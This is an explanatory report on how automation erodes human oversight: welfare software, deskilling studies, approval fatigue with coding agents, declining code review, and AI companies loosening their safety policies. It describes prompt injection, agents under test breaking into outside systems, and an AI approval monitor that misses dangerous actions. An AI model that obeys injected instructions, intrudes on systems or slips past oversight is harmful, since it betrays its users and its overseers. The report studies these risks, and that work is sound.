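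Another Australian system, the Targeted Compliance Framework, suspends or cuts payments to jobseekers who miss their obligations. Parliament changed the law to require officials to consider a person's circumstances before imposing the heaviest penalties, but nobody reprogrammed the software to match. In August 2025 the Ombudsman found that the government was running the framework unlawfully. Carney reports that the system also counted a 28-day deadline from the wrong date, which put an estimated 310,000 people at risk of losing their benefit.

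The Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The same day, it sent parliament its reply to the committee, Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief met reactie kabinet op rapport 'Ongekend onrecht'* (2021), with a scheme to pay affected parents a fixed sum of €30,000. Prosecutors had decided earlier that month not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The government has since recognized more than 40,000 parents as victims.

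Compensation for their actual losses has been slow. In 2026 the foundation that handles most of these claims was settling about 300 a month but needed to settle 675 to meet the government's end-of-2027 target, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). Sandra Palmen, the minister who ordered it to speed up, was the lawyer whose advice the office had ignored in 2017.

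Some compensation may have gone to people who were not victims. A Dutch court found that one family, which had received more than €690,000, had not been treated unfairly. Officials had assumed that the benefits office stopped the mother's benefit without warning, but the office's register of letters showed repeated requests for proof. Government auditors did not check that register until 2025. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton*, which relays reporting by the newspaper NRC, says that thousands of other parents may have received compensation on the same assumption. The family's lawyer disputes the court's reasoning.

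Some families may be owed more than they have received. In November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable to three children whose mother had already received €197,092. According to De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*, the office had reclaimed, offset or withheld over €200,000 from her across eight benefit years, part of it correctly. The court treated the case as exceptional, so other children cannot automatically rely on the ruling.

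Dutch judges have also changed how they treat one another's rulings. In June 2026 the Council of State found that decisions on actual losses had completely stalled, and that fining the benefits office for delays no longer helped. The Midden-Nederland district court refused to follow this ruling. Its judges reasoned that parents could not enforce a ruling without a fine, and ordered the office to pay €50 for each day it missed a new deadline. Blik op nieuws' *Rechtbank legt dwangsommen op aan Dienst Toeslagen voor te trage hersteloperatie* reports that the judges justified this unusual step by citing a lesson the Council itself had drawn from the scandal, that courts need dissent.

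## How delegation weakens the skill needed to judge it

When Australian welfare officers read each file before raising a debt, they also got practice in judging cases. Software that makes the decisions removes that practice. The remaining staff are still expected to notice when the software is wrong, but they have less and less recent experience of the work. Losing an ability through lack of practice, or never acquiring it, is called deskilling.

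### What automation leaves for people

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in industrial plants where operators had once controlled the process by hand. Designers often considered operators unreliable and tried to remove them, but they could automate only what they knew how to automate. The operators were left with an arbitrary collection of tasks, mostly watching the machine and taking over when it failed.

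Taking over is hard for someone who has only been watching. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few small adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and then overcorrects. This skill fades without use, so a veteran who has spent years watching may perform like a beginner. Something has usually gone wrong by the time she has to take over, and Bainbridge concluded that she needs more skill than the average operator. She also needs time to learn what the process is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it.

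Even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens, so a plant needs automatic alarms, and then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" for an operator to check the decisions of a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than the operator.

She also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

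### The loop

Suppose the imaginary refund software gets 20 claims in 1,000 wrong. Clerks who until recently decided claims themselves check every case and object to 16 of the mistakes. After two years of only approving the software's decisions, they still read every case but have become worse at spotting doctored receipts, and they catch 8. Objections have halved, which looks like an improvement in the software, but the mistakes that reach customers have tripled from 4 to 12. The manager sees fewer objections and lets the software settle larger claims alone, which gives the clerks even less practice.

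Better software doesn't necessarily make up for this. If its errors fell from 20 to 10 over the same two years, the clerks would object to only 4 of them, and 6 would get through instead of the original 4.

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), an opinion article, describes the same loop and applies it to European law. Regulators expect people who review automated decisions to have the authority and knowledge to overrule them. The law can give reviewers that authority, but they may no longer have the knowledge. The article offers no new data on whether this happens. Most available studies test only the first link in the loop, whether less practice leads to less ability.

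### Losing a skill: doctors and pilots

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced software to mark suspected growths on the screen. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, the software ran only on some days, so the researchers could see how doctors performed without it.

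In the three months before the software arrived, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 per cent. In the three months after, on days without the software, they found adenomas in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The uncertainty range for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

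The comparison has a serious weakness because the centres were busier in the second period. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening program in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second. Doctors may have looked less carefully as a result, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than without it a few months earlier. In earlier randomized trials, such software had raised detection by an average of about 8 percentage points. Either doctors also became less careful when using the software, or something else about the second period lowered detection.

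The 25.3 per cent rate with AI is 2.9 points higher than the rate in examinations without AI in the same months, but 3.1 points lower than the rate before AI was introduced. If the deskilling is real, a trial that compares AI-assisted examinations with unassisted ones by doctors who use AI on other days will overstate AI's benefit, because those doctors' unassisted performance has already fallen.

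Three months is also a short time to lose an ability built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI may become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. That would be a change of habit, which might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but the study's results fit either explanation.

Airline pilots have had much longer to lose skills. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and turned off different parts of the automation. Only 2 of the 16 ever practised flying with neither the autopilot nor the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer. The pilots could still mostly fly without them.

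The pilots had more trouble with the mental tasks that computers normally handle, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step, and recognizing a failed instrument after the experimenters had secretly disabled the warnings. When they navigated without the flight computer, which none of them practised, they missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of 4,686 feet. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse on these tasks.

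The experiment had 16 volunteers and no earlier scores for comparison, so it shows what these pilots could do in the simulator but not how much skill they had lost. But it agrees with a 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained people to fly on instruments and retested them after four months without flying. The trainees' hand skills had lasted, but their mental skills had deteriorated significantly. Pilots need those mental skills to judge the automation, because they have to know where the aircraft should be to notice that the computer is taking it somewhere else.

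People can also lose confidence in their own judgment. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) cites research in which doctors became less sure of their own diagnoses after relying on decision-support software. It also cites research in which auditors who had worked mainly with such software did audit tasks less well than equally experienced colleagues. A clerk who still spots a mistake but doubts herself may not object, so the cycle of delegation and weaker oversight can continue even where the skill survives.

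### Never acquiring a skill: programmers and students

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested 52 programmers as they learned to use Trio, a tool for writing software that does several things at once. None had used it before. The experiment came out of a research program at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and a randomly chosen half had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

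According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the other group 67 per cent. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be chance. The quiz tested whether people understood the concepts, could read code and could find faults in it, which are the abilities they would need to check an AI's work. It had no questions on writing code. The gap was widest on finding faults. Programmers without AI had run into a median of three errors, which they had to fix, while those with AI had run into one.

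Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four participants who had it write everything averaged 39 per cent, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 per cent. But participants chose their own approach, so the second group may have scored higher because they were keener to learn.

The experiment lasted about an hour, and the quiz came straight after the tasks, so it provides little evidence about skills that take years to build. Participants also had no job that depended on knowing Trio, and they were told to work fast. Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses from newer tools that write and run code with less human involvement, though they did not test any. Anthropic sells such tools, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

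Results from other recent trials are mixed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews them, including trials by Bastani and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, Barcaui, Contractor and Reyes, and Kumar and colleagues. In the table, SD means standard deviation, and a gain of 1 SD would move an average person ahead of about 84 per cent of the others.

| Trial | Participants | What the AI did | Result afterwards |
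|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | About 1,000 high-school maths students | Gave answers during practice | Exam scores without AI 17% lower |
| | | Gave hints instead of answers | No detectable loss |
| Liu and colleagues | 1,222 people in several trials | Helped on request | About 0.42 SD worse without AI, mostly among people who had asked for solutions |
| Barcaui | 120 learners | Answered anything they asked | 11 points lower on a surprise test 45 days later |
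| Contractor and Reyes | 211 learners | Helped on request | 0.27 SD better without AI; most of the gain lasted a week |
| Kumar and colleagues | 968 people practising empathic conversation | Assessed and guided their attempts | 0.98 SD better on most measures |

In Bastani's trial, students whose chatbot gave answers did 48 per cent better than others during practice. A teacher who looked only at their practice work would have thought they were learning faster.

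Fan concludes that these trials do not support a claim about whole populations in either direction. The trials are small and specific, and the companies that hold records of millions of AI conversations do not know whether the users learned anything. She also thinks the result probably depends on who does the mental work, though this has not been established. Researchers have randomly assigned people to different kinds of AI help, but they can't control how hard someone thinks.

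### When an institution loses its experts

An organization can lose its judgement even if none of its staff get worse. The refund desk's veterans might keep their skills until they retire, then be replaced by newcomers who have never decided a claim. In Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, Matt Beane of the University of California, Santa Barbara, argues that AI lets senior programmers work faster but can harm younger workers, who learn by collaborating with experts.

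There is less evidence for this loss than for the other two. Economists have modelled it, and some firms that adopted AI have hired fewer junior staff, but other causes may explain much of that decline. Hiring figures don't measure whether a firm can still tell good work from bad. Testing that would mean giving a department cases with known errors every few years and counting how many it catches.

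Outside regulators have the same problem. According to the World Economic Forum article, the European Union's AI Office must draw much of its expertise from the companies it regulates, because that is where people get the practice.

### Is the lost skill still needed?

Some lost skills are no longer needed, and few people mind that calculators have weakened their mental arithmetic. Buijsman and colleagues accept that a programmer may reasonably lose some ability to write code alone if she produces better code with AI than she ever did without it. In the refund example, better software could likewise make up for the clerks' weaker checking. If the software's errors fell to 5 in 1,000, clerks who caught only two in five would let 3 through, fewer than the original 4.

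There is good evidence that AI improves people's work while they are using it. But this justifies letting their own skills lapse only if the machine is always available and nobody relies on them to catch its mistakes. When Air France 447's airspeed sensors iced over, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots needed skills they had not had to use for hours. An organization that calls a skill obsolete should therefore stop relying on people who have lost it to catch the machine's mistakes.

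Others reply that people can judge work they could not produce, as a diner can judge a meal. Two participants in Shen and Tamkin's experiment give this some support. They had the AI write the code, then asked the AI questions until they understood the result, and they averaged 86 per cent, the highest score of any group. Participants who typed out the AI's code by hand learned no more than those who pasted it in. So people may not need to write code to understand it, but they seem to need to work at understanding it. However, two people are a very small sample, and the experiment as a whole found a loss in the abilities that judging requires.

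The third reply is that AI can help check AI. Bainbridge would partly agree, since she thought only automatic alarms could watch for rare faults. These studies offer little evidence on this. Four of Shen and Tamkin's participants repeatedly asked the assistant to fix or confirm their code, and they scored 24 per cent on the quiz, the lowest of any group. The quiz measured what they understood, not whether their code worked. Everyone in the AI group completed both tasks, while 4 of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second. An AI checker might therefore catch many mistakes while its users understand less. They would then depend on the checker and need another way to find out when it was wrong, especially if it tended to miss the same mistakes as the first system.

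### What might keep the skill alive

Yuichi Mori, one of the colonoscopy researchers, told Scientific American, "There is no established solution against deskilling right now." The usual proposal is scheduled work without AI. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, and the World Economic Forum article recommends that institutions require similar practice for office workers.

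The Polish doctors did nearly half of their examinations in the second period without AI, and detection in those examinations still fell. This suggests that switching the software off now and then may not be enough to preserve skill. It does not refute the remedy, because the centres arranged the AI-free days for a trial rather than as practice, and nobody told the doctors what they had missed. The researchers could see the fall only because the doctors sometimes worked alone. A firm that never turns its software off has no way of measuring what its staff can still do without it.

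In 2013 aviation regulators in the United States and Europe advised airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed. This advice addresses hand-flying skills, which Casner and colleagues found mostly intact. Eleven of the 16 pilots in their study sometimes turned off the autopilot, but they usually kept the flight director on, so the computer was still working out what to do. Pilots would protect their judgement by practising navigation without the flight computer, or at least by checking its plan against a chart. Clerks at the refund desk could similarly decide some claims before seeing the software's answer, then compare the two.

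Simulators let operators practice rare emergencies safely, but only those that somebody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies rather than set responses. She also pointed out that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because operators so seldom have to step in. A manager is likely to find that spending hard to defend when operators so rarely use the training.

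Separate training paths have the best evidence, at least for learners. Both versions in Bastani's study used the same model, and the one that gave students hints avoided the detectable loss. Kumar's participants did the work themselves, and the AI assessed it. But simply holding back answers can fail. In a trial of 329 students that Fan describes, those who received only prompts to reflect were much less likely to revise their work than those told what to change.

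None of these trials followed trainees into a job, where deadlines give juniors a reason to ask the software for the answer. A firm that wants juniors to learn would have to let them work more slowly than the software, and pay for that time before it knows which of them will stay.

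## How people approve more as AI agents do more

An AI agent working on someone's computer can pause for approval before it acts. Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent to fix a fault in a website, and the agent proposes to run the site's tests, change two files and delete a folder that looks out of date. Before each action, the agent displays the command, and the programmer allows or refuses it. Developers call this an approval prompt.

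*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle files, describes several ways users can avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

| Step | What the person does | What can happen unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Reads every command and clicks yes or no | Effects the command doesn't make obvious |
| Approve by category | Clicks "always allow" for a type of command | Any later command of that type |
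| Let software approve | Starts the task; a second program blocks what looks dangerous | Whatever the second program lets through |
| Review afterwards | Reads the finished work before using it | Harm done along the way, such as a deleted folder |
| Do not review | Uses the result | Everything |

Approving a whole category of actions can permit more than people expect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a command that runs a script called setup.py. The command looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions, so a user who always allows scripts has also allowed whatever the agent later writes into one.

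### What changes with experience

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts out asking users to approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found from the product's records that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, they did so in more than 40 per cent.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with about 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops, asks a question or is interrupted.

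Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds that hardly changed over several months, but the longest turns grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth and did not jump when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks better models were not the only cause. The company suggests that heavy users came to trust the agent and gave it more ambitious work.

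Anthropic calls the gap between what its models can do and what users let them do a "deployment overhang". It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but warns that this estimate is not directly comparable with its measure of what users allow. A 50% success rate is also a poor reason to leave the model unsupervised on such tasks.

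### Why the figures fit both drift and learning

Anthropic thinks users supervise differently as they gain experience. Beginners check every action, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Records of the company's own staff give this some support. From August to December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, and the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, although Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

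The same figures could describe people who check less, because an interruption is not always a check. When Claude sorted a sample of interruptions by reason, 32 per cent supplied missing context or corrections, and 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users interrupted because they already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Preventing harm was not one of the common reasons, though some of the corrections may have prevented some.

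The interruption rate also leaves out refusals. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93 per cent of approval prompts, so they refuse about 7 per cent. If a turn contained ten prompts and each refusal were independent, a user who answered them all would refuse at least one in 52 per cent of turns. If that user switched to automatic approval and interrupted 9 per cent of turns, they would be intervening much less than before, although the published interruption rate had nearly doubled. With one prompt per turn, the share of turns in which they intervened would rise only slightly, from 7 to 9 per cent. Most turns last under a minute, so one prompt per turn may be closer to ordinary work, and ten may be closer to the long tasks where most could go wrong.

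Some of the change may not come from experience. People who distrusted the agent probably stopped using it long before 750 sessions, and others may have wanted automatic approval from the start but taken a while to find the setting. To separate drift from learning, Anthropic would need to count the harmful actions that beginners and experienced users each let through.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones. One reason is that nobody can approve every step when a task has hundreds. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions were irreversible, or about 8,000 in the sample.

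Anthropic concluded that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells agents and gains from fewer interruptions, but independent evidence suggests that many approvals mean little.

### What 93 per cent acceptance means

A user who accepts 93 of 100 permission prompts may have read them all and found 93 harmless, or may have stopped reading them, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. In *Options, Not Clicks*, a 2026 study of a new design for permission requests, 13 of 16 participants said they used "always allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only 3 read prompts carefully. The sample is too small to estimate how common this is. Of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involved users who had switched prompts off, and 31 involved prompts that did not explain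 what a command would do to their files.

Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which a second AI model judges risky actions in place of the user. The company justified this partly by noting that users approve 93 per cent of prompts "anyway". The managers of the imaginary refund desk reasoned the same way when clerks rejected only 1 prepared decision in 100.

Anthropic tested the approving model on 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions with Anthropic employees, and the model let 17 per cent through. It wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions. Anthropic says auto mode is a large improvement for someone who had turned off all prompts, but "arguably a regression" for someone who read each one carefully. If most users have already stopped reading the prompts, a firm will find auto mode safer than current practice but may not find it safer than the original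 design.

Both comparisons are incomplete because Anthropic doesn't report how many dangerous prompts its users accept. Some of the 52 actions were in the test only because an employee had refused them, so people had already caught those.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, sometimes because the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session. Mulloy made a similar inference when he checked O-ring damage against NASA's "experience base".

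Switching on auto mode also cancels some blanket permissions, such as permission to run any script, that many people had set up for convenience. It is unusual for a product to undo an earlier reduction in checking.

### Complacency and the operators who pressed "proceed"

Psychologists studied this behaviour long before AI agents. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey distinguished automation complacency from automation bias. Complacency is poor monitoring of a machine that usually works, and it appears mostly when other tasks compete for people's attention. Automation bias is relying on a machine's advice instead of looking at the evidence. It leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that the machine does not flag.

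A programmer who answers prompts for one agent while writing instructions for another is probably prone to complacency. Auto mode could encourage automation bias, because users may take the absence of a warning to mean that nothing is wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey found that both problems affect experts as well as beginners, and that practice alone does not cure complacency. Anthropic's experienced users may therefore not be immune.

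The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, shows how dangerous the habit of proceeding can be. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who later investigated the accidents, found that the machine often paused treatment with a terse error message. Operators could resume by pressing "P", for proceed, and they had become used to frequent faults that did patients no harm.

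In 1985, a radiation therapy machine at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, stopped within seconds of starting a treatment and displayed that the patient had received no dose. The operator pressed P to proceed, and pressed it again when the machine kept pausing. The patient had received a severe overdose.

The operator had little reason to do anything else, because the display was wrong, the procedure allowed her to continue, and earlier pauses had been harmless. Faulty software caused the overdoses, and the Therac-25 lacked the hardware locks that had protected patients on an earlier model. The manufacturer could point to the prompt as a safeguard, but the operator could not have used it to recognize the danger. Coding agents cause a milder version of this problem when they ask users to approve a line of code without explaining what it does.

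Accountability may reduce automation bias. In a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, cited in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), people who felt accountable for their decisions checked the machine more and showed less of this bias.

### Reading the code afterwards

Programmers usually submit a change to shared software as a pull request, which a colleague reads before merging it into the main code. This review happens after the agent has finished and leaves better records than clicks on an approval prompt.

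In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests in public projects during 2025. Reviewers approved 27.9 per cent of the time in their first tenth of reviews and 42.4 per cent in their last. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

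Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, since a reviewer who had learned to trust an agent would approve more but inspect just as closely. That argument is weak, because better code also attracts fewer comments. Their stronger evidence is that approval rose with a reviewer's own experience and hardly at all with the date. If approval rose mainly because the agents improved, newcomers late in the year should also have approved more. Reviewers might still have learned which kinds of agent work were reliable. The researchers did not measure the code's quality directly and do not rule out that it improved.

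A heavier workload can reduce review even if attitudes don't change. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests with AI. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent.

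| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed | 89 | 211 |
| A person reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

The numbers in the table are approximate because they combine the study's growth figure with its review shares. The company's staff reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number nobody reviewed grew ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, so careful review would have looked steady to that reviewer. Silent approvals per reviewer doubled, and the share of pull requests that AI reviewers covered rose from 19 per cent to 84 per cent.

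He and colleagues looked for damage and found none. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly across the company and did not rise among developers who had started using AI. These rough measures miss undiscovered faults and code that will be hard to maintain. But they are a reason to take the company's choice seriously, since it could have been reviewing more than it needed to.

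*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." StrongDM adopted this rule openly, so it is not an example of drift.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 84 per cent of agents' pull requests in popular public projects had no recorded review or only reviews by other agents. Project owners may have read some of these pull requests without leaving a comment.

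This trend is not universal. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that 34 per cent of public projects receiving pull requests from agents merged all of them without review in May 2025, but only 13 per cent did by February 2026. Among projects that skipped some reviews, agents' changes to tests went unreviewed 69 per cent of the time and their bug fixes 25 per cent, which suggests that people were choosing what to review. A study of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), also found that people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code.

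So the amount of checking depends on the project and its workload, and people can increase it again. The public projects only had to change their habits to do this, while the company in He and colleagues' study would have had to find more reviewers or accept less code.

### Rehberger on insecure agents

In a December 2025 essay quoted in Willison (2025), the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's term "normalization of deviance" to AI agents. His main worry is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an agent will read. The agent may then obey the attacker instead of its user. He argues that language models do not follow instructions consistently, yet more and more companies let model output trigger important actions without a check.

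Most of the time nothing bad happens, so vendors and their customers reason that "it worked last time" and relax or drop human oversight. Rehberger argues that they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security."

Attackers also choose when to strike. An agent that can access only a test folder may go unattacked for a year because it has nothing worth stealing. Its owner might then cite that year without attacks as a reason to connect it to the company's bank account, which would give attackers a motive.

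The comparison with NASA is looser here because NASA's engineers knew about the damage they accepted, while a company may never learn that its agent obeyed a hidden instruction. The company can therefore become careless without having accepted any known anomaly. This is closer to how uneventful flights reassured people between NASA's damaged ones than to Vaughan's cycle of review. The essay is also one expert's diagnosis and does not measure how many companies have become less careful. In 2026, agents under test at AI companies did break into outside organizations' systems, which led their developers to pause some work.

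### Delegation inside the companies that build AI

AI developers use their own agents heavily and publish figures about it. Most count either code or research tasks.

| Company and date | Share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before February 2025 | Low single digits | Code merged into production that Claude wrote |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Over 80% | The same |
| Google and OpenAI, 2026 | 75% or more | New code that AI wrote |
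| Anthropic, February 2026 | Under 1% | Research and development work that Claude "leads" |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 26% | The same |

The Decoder's headline put the share of Anthropic's code written by Claude above 90 per cent, but its article gave 80 per cent, as did The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Bodkin and colleagues collected the 2026 statements by Google and OpenAI and the August figure for research. All of the numbers come from the companies themselves, which may not count code in the same way.

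The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much people have handed over. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's engineers shipped an average of eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80 per cent of it, people still wrote 1.6 times as much as in 2024, when they wrote nearly all of it. Some of that increase may come from how Anthropic attributes code. The larger change is that there is eight times as much code per engineer to read. Anthropic predicts that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude produces it.

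On an automation scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. This is closest to the approval step on the scale used for the refund desk. Claude at least "collaborated" on more than 90 per cent of the work. Anthropic's own models rated the work, so a change in how they judge could account for part of the rise from under 1 per cent.

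Bodkin and colleagues object that a person can meet this definition without understanding the work. Someone may approve an experiment because its results look good and never learn how the code produced them. The companies publish how often people intervene, but these figures don't distinguish people who understand the code from those who keep asking for another attempt until the output looks right.

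Giving AI more research to do can still be reasonable. According to The Next Web, Anthropic published a demonstration in April 2026 in which nine Claude agents worked on an AI safety problem. They closed 97 per cent of the performance gap that the task measured, in 800 combined hours of work and at a cost of about $18,000. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent in a week. One task chosen by the company is weak evidence about the other research it delegates, but a manager who had seen that result would have a reason beyond habit to delegate similar work.

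Two OpenAI researchers have described staff reading code less closely. Daniel Selsam wrote in 2026 that he barely looks at raw code any more, and that his colleagues are losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of research done by models. The other, who posts as roon, wrote that staff had no real choice but to ask one copy of GPT-6 Astra, the company's newest model, to read what another had produced. He thought people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

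Bodkin and colleagues quote these remarks by two people to support their own proposal for testing whether staff understand their work. The researchers also found a measurable sign of the same change. In leading open-source AI projects, the amount of new code rose up to June 2026 while human review comments per line fell, and code from automated accounts received far fewer comments per line.

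## How AI developers have rewritten their own safety limits

Staff at an AI company can gradually read less of the company's code without anyone changing a rule. But AI companies also have written rules about how dangerous a model may become before they must act, and they have revised those rules repeatedly since 2023.

Anthropic published the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It lists dangerous abilities a model might acquire, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company must then have in place. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, counts 11 companies that have adopted similar policies since Anthropic did. Each company writes its own limits, tests its own models against them, and can change the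 limits later.

### Four mechanisms

Barkett and colleagues argue that four mechanisms from research on past disasters also operate at the companies building the most capable AI.

Production pressure comes from competition among a handful of companies and between the United States and China. Companies come to see a safety test that might delay a release as an obstacle, and staff who urge caution have to persuade those who want speed. False assurance builds up as companies release models and nothing terrible happens. They count each such release as evidence that the model and its tests were sound, so stricter rules become harder to argue for even as models grow more capable.

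Structural secrecy arises because safety staff, product staff and executives have different information and incentives, so a worrying test result may never affect the decision to release. Barkett and colleagues cite safety researchers who left AI companies and publicly complained that products came before safety. Independent oversight is weak because the companies define, run and enforce their own tests, much as Boeing employees did safety analysis for the FAA. Outsiders struggle to develop the expertise to evaluate these models, since people learn it mainly by building them.

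The paper claims that these mechanisms appeared one at a time in earlier disasters and appear together in AI companies. But all four were at work at NASA in the Challenger disaster.

Barkett and colleagues admit that they cannot prove normalization is happening now, because the full evidence for it exists only after a disaster. They also acknowledge that resignations and revised policies could come from companies that are learning under difficult conditions. They note two differences from NASA. Engineers could measure the erosion of an O-ring, but it may be impossible to tell whether an AI system's odd behaviour is an anomaly. AI companies also employ large safety teams and publish warnings about their own products, which NASA did not do to the same degree. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness is not enough if the organization stays the same, but concede that this is easier to assert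 than to verify. The loss of Columbia gives their reply some support, since NASA had known about foam strikes for two decades.

### Learning or normalization?

Barkett and colleagues propose a partial test, which they have not yet run. If a company is learning, they would expect it to revise its safety policy in response to new information about safety, and to refine or strengthen its thresholds. If deviance is becoming normal, they would expect revisions to follow competitors' moves, the wording to become more permissive, and clauses about competitors to become more entrenched.

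The table is a rough start and covers only Anthropic and OpenAI. It draws mainly on Anthropic's (2026) online log of revisions, Williams and Freund's comparison of the old and new texts, and press reports about OpenAI. Google DeepMind adopted a broadly similar framework soon after Anthropic, and a full test would have to include its revisions too.

| Revision | Old text | New text | Reason given | What came before |
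|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Full tests at least every three months | Every six months | The short interval led to rushed, poorer tests | One round of tests finished three days late |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No clause on competitors | May adjust safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | A rival's release could change the overall risk | Growing competition, according to press reports |
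| Anthropic, May 2025 | Security need not stop "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | Security need not stop any sophisticated or state-compromised insider | A "minor revision" | Anthropic first applied this security standard the same month |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No training or release unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable | Delay required only if Anthropic is clearly ahead or all close rivals are safe | A lone pause could let the least careful developers set the pace | Stronger competition and little federal action on AI safety |
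| Anthropic, February 2026 | Extra safety case once a model can do all of an entry-level researcher's work | Threshold raised to a doubling of the pace of AI progress; the safety case becomes advice to the industry | Thresholds in general had proved ambiguous | Two weeks earlier, Anthropic said the old threshold was getting hard to rule out |
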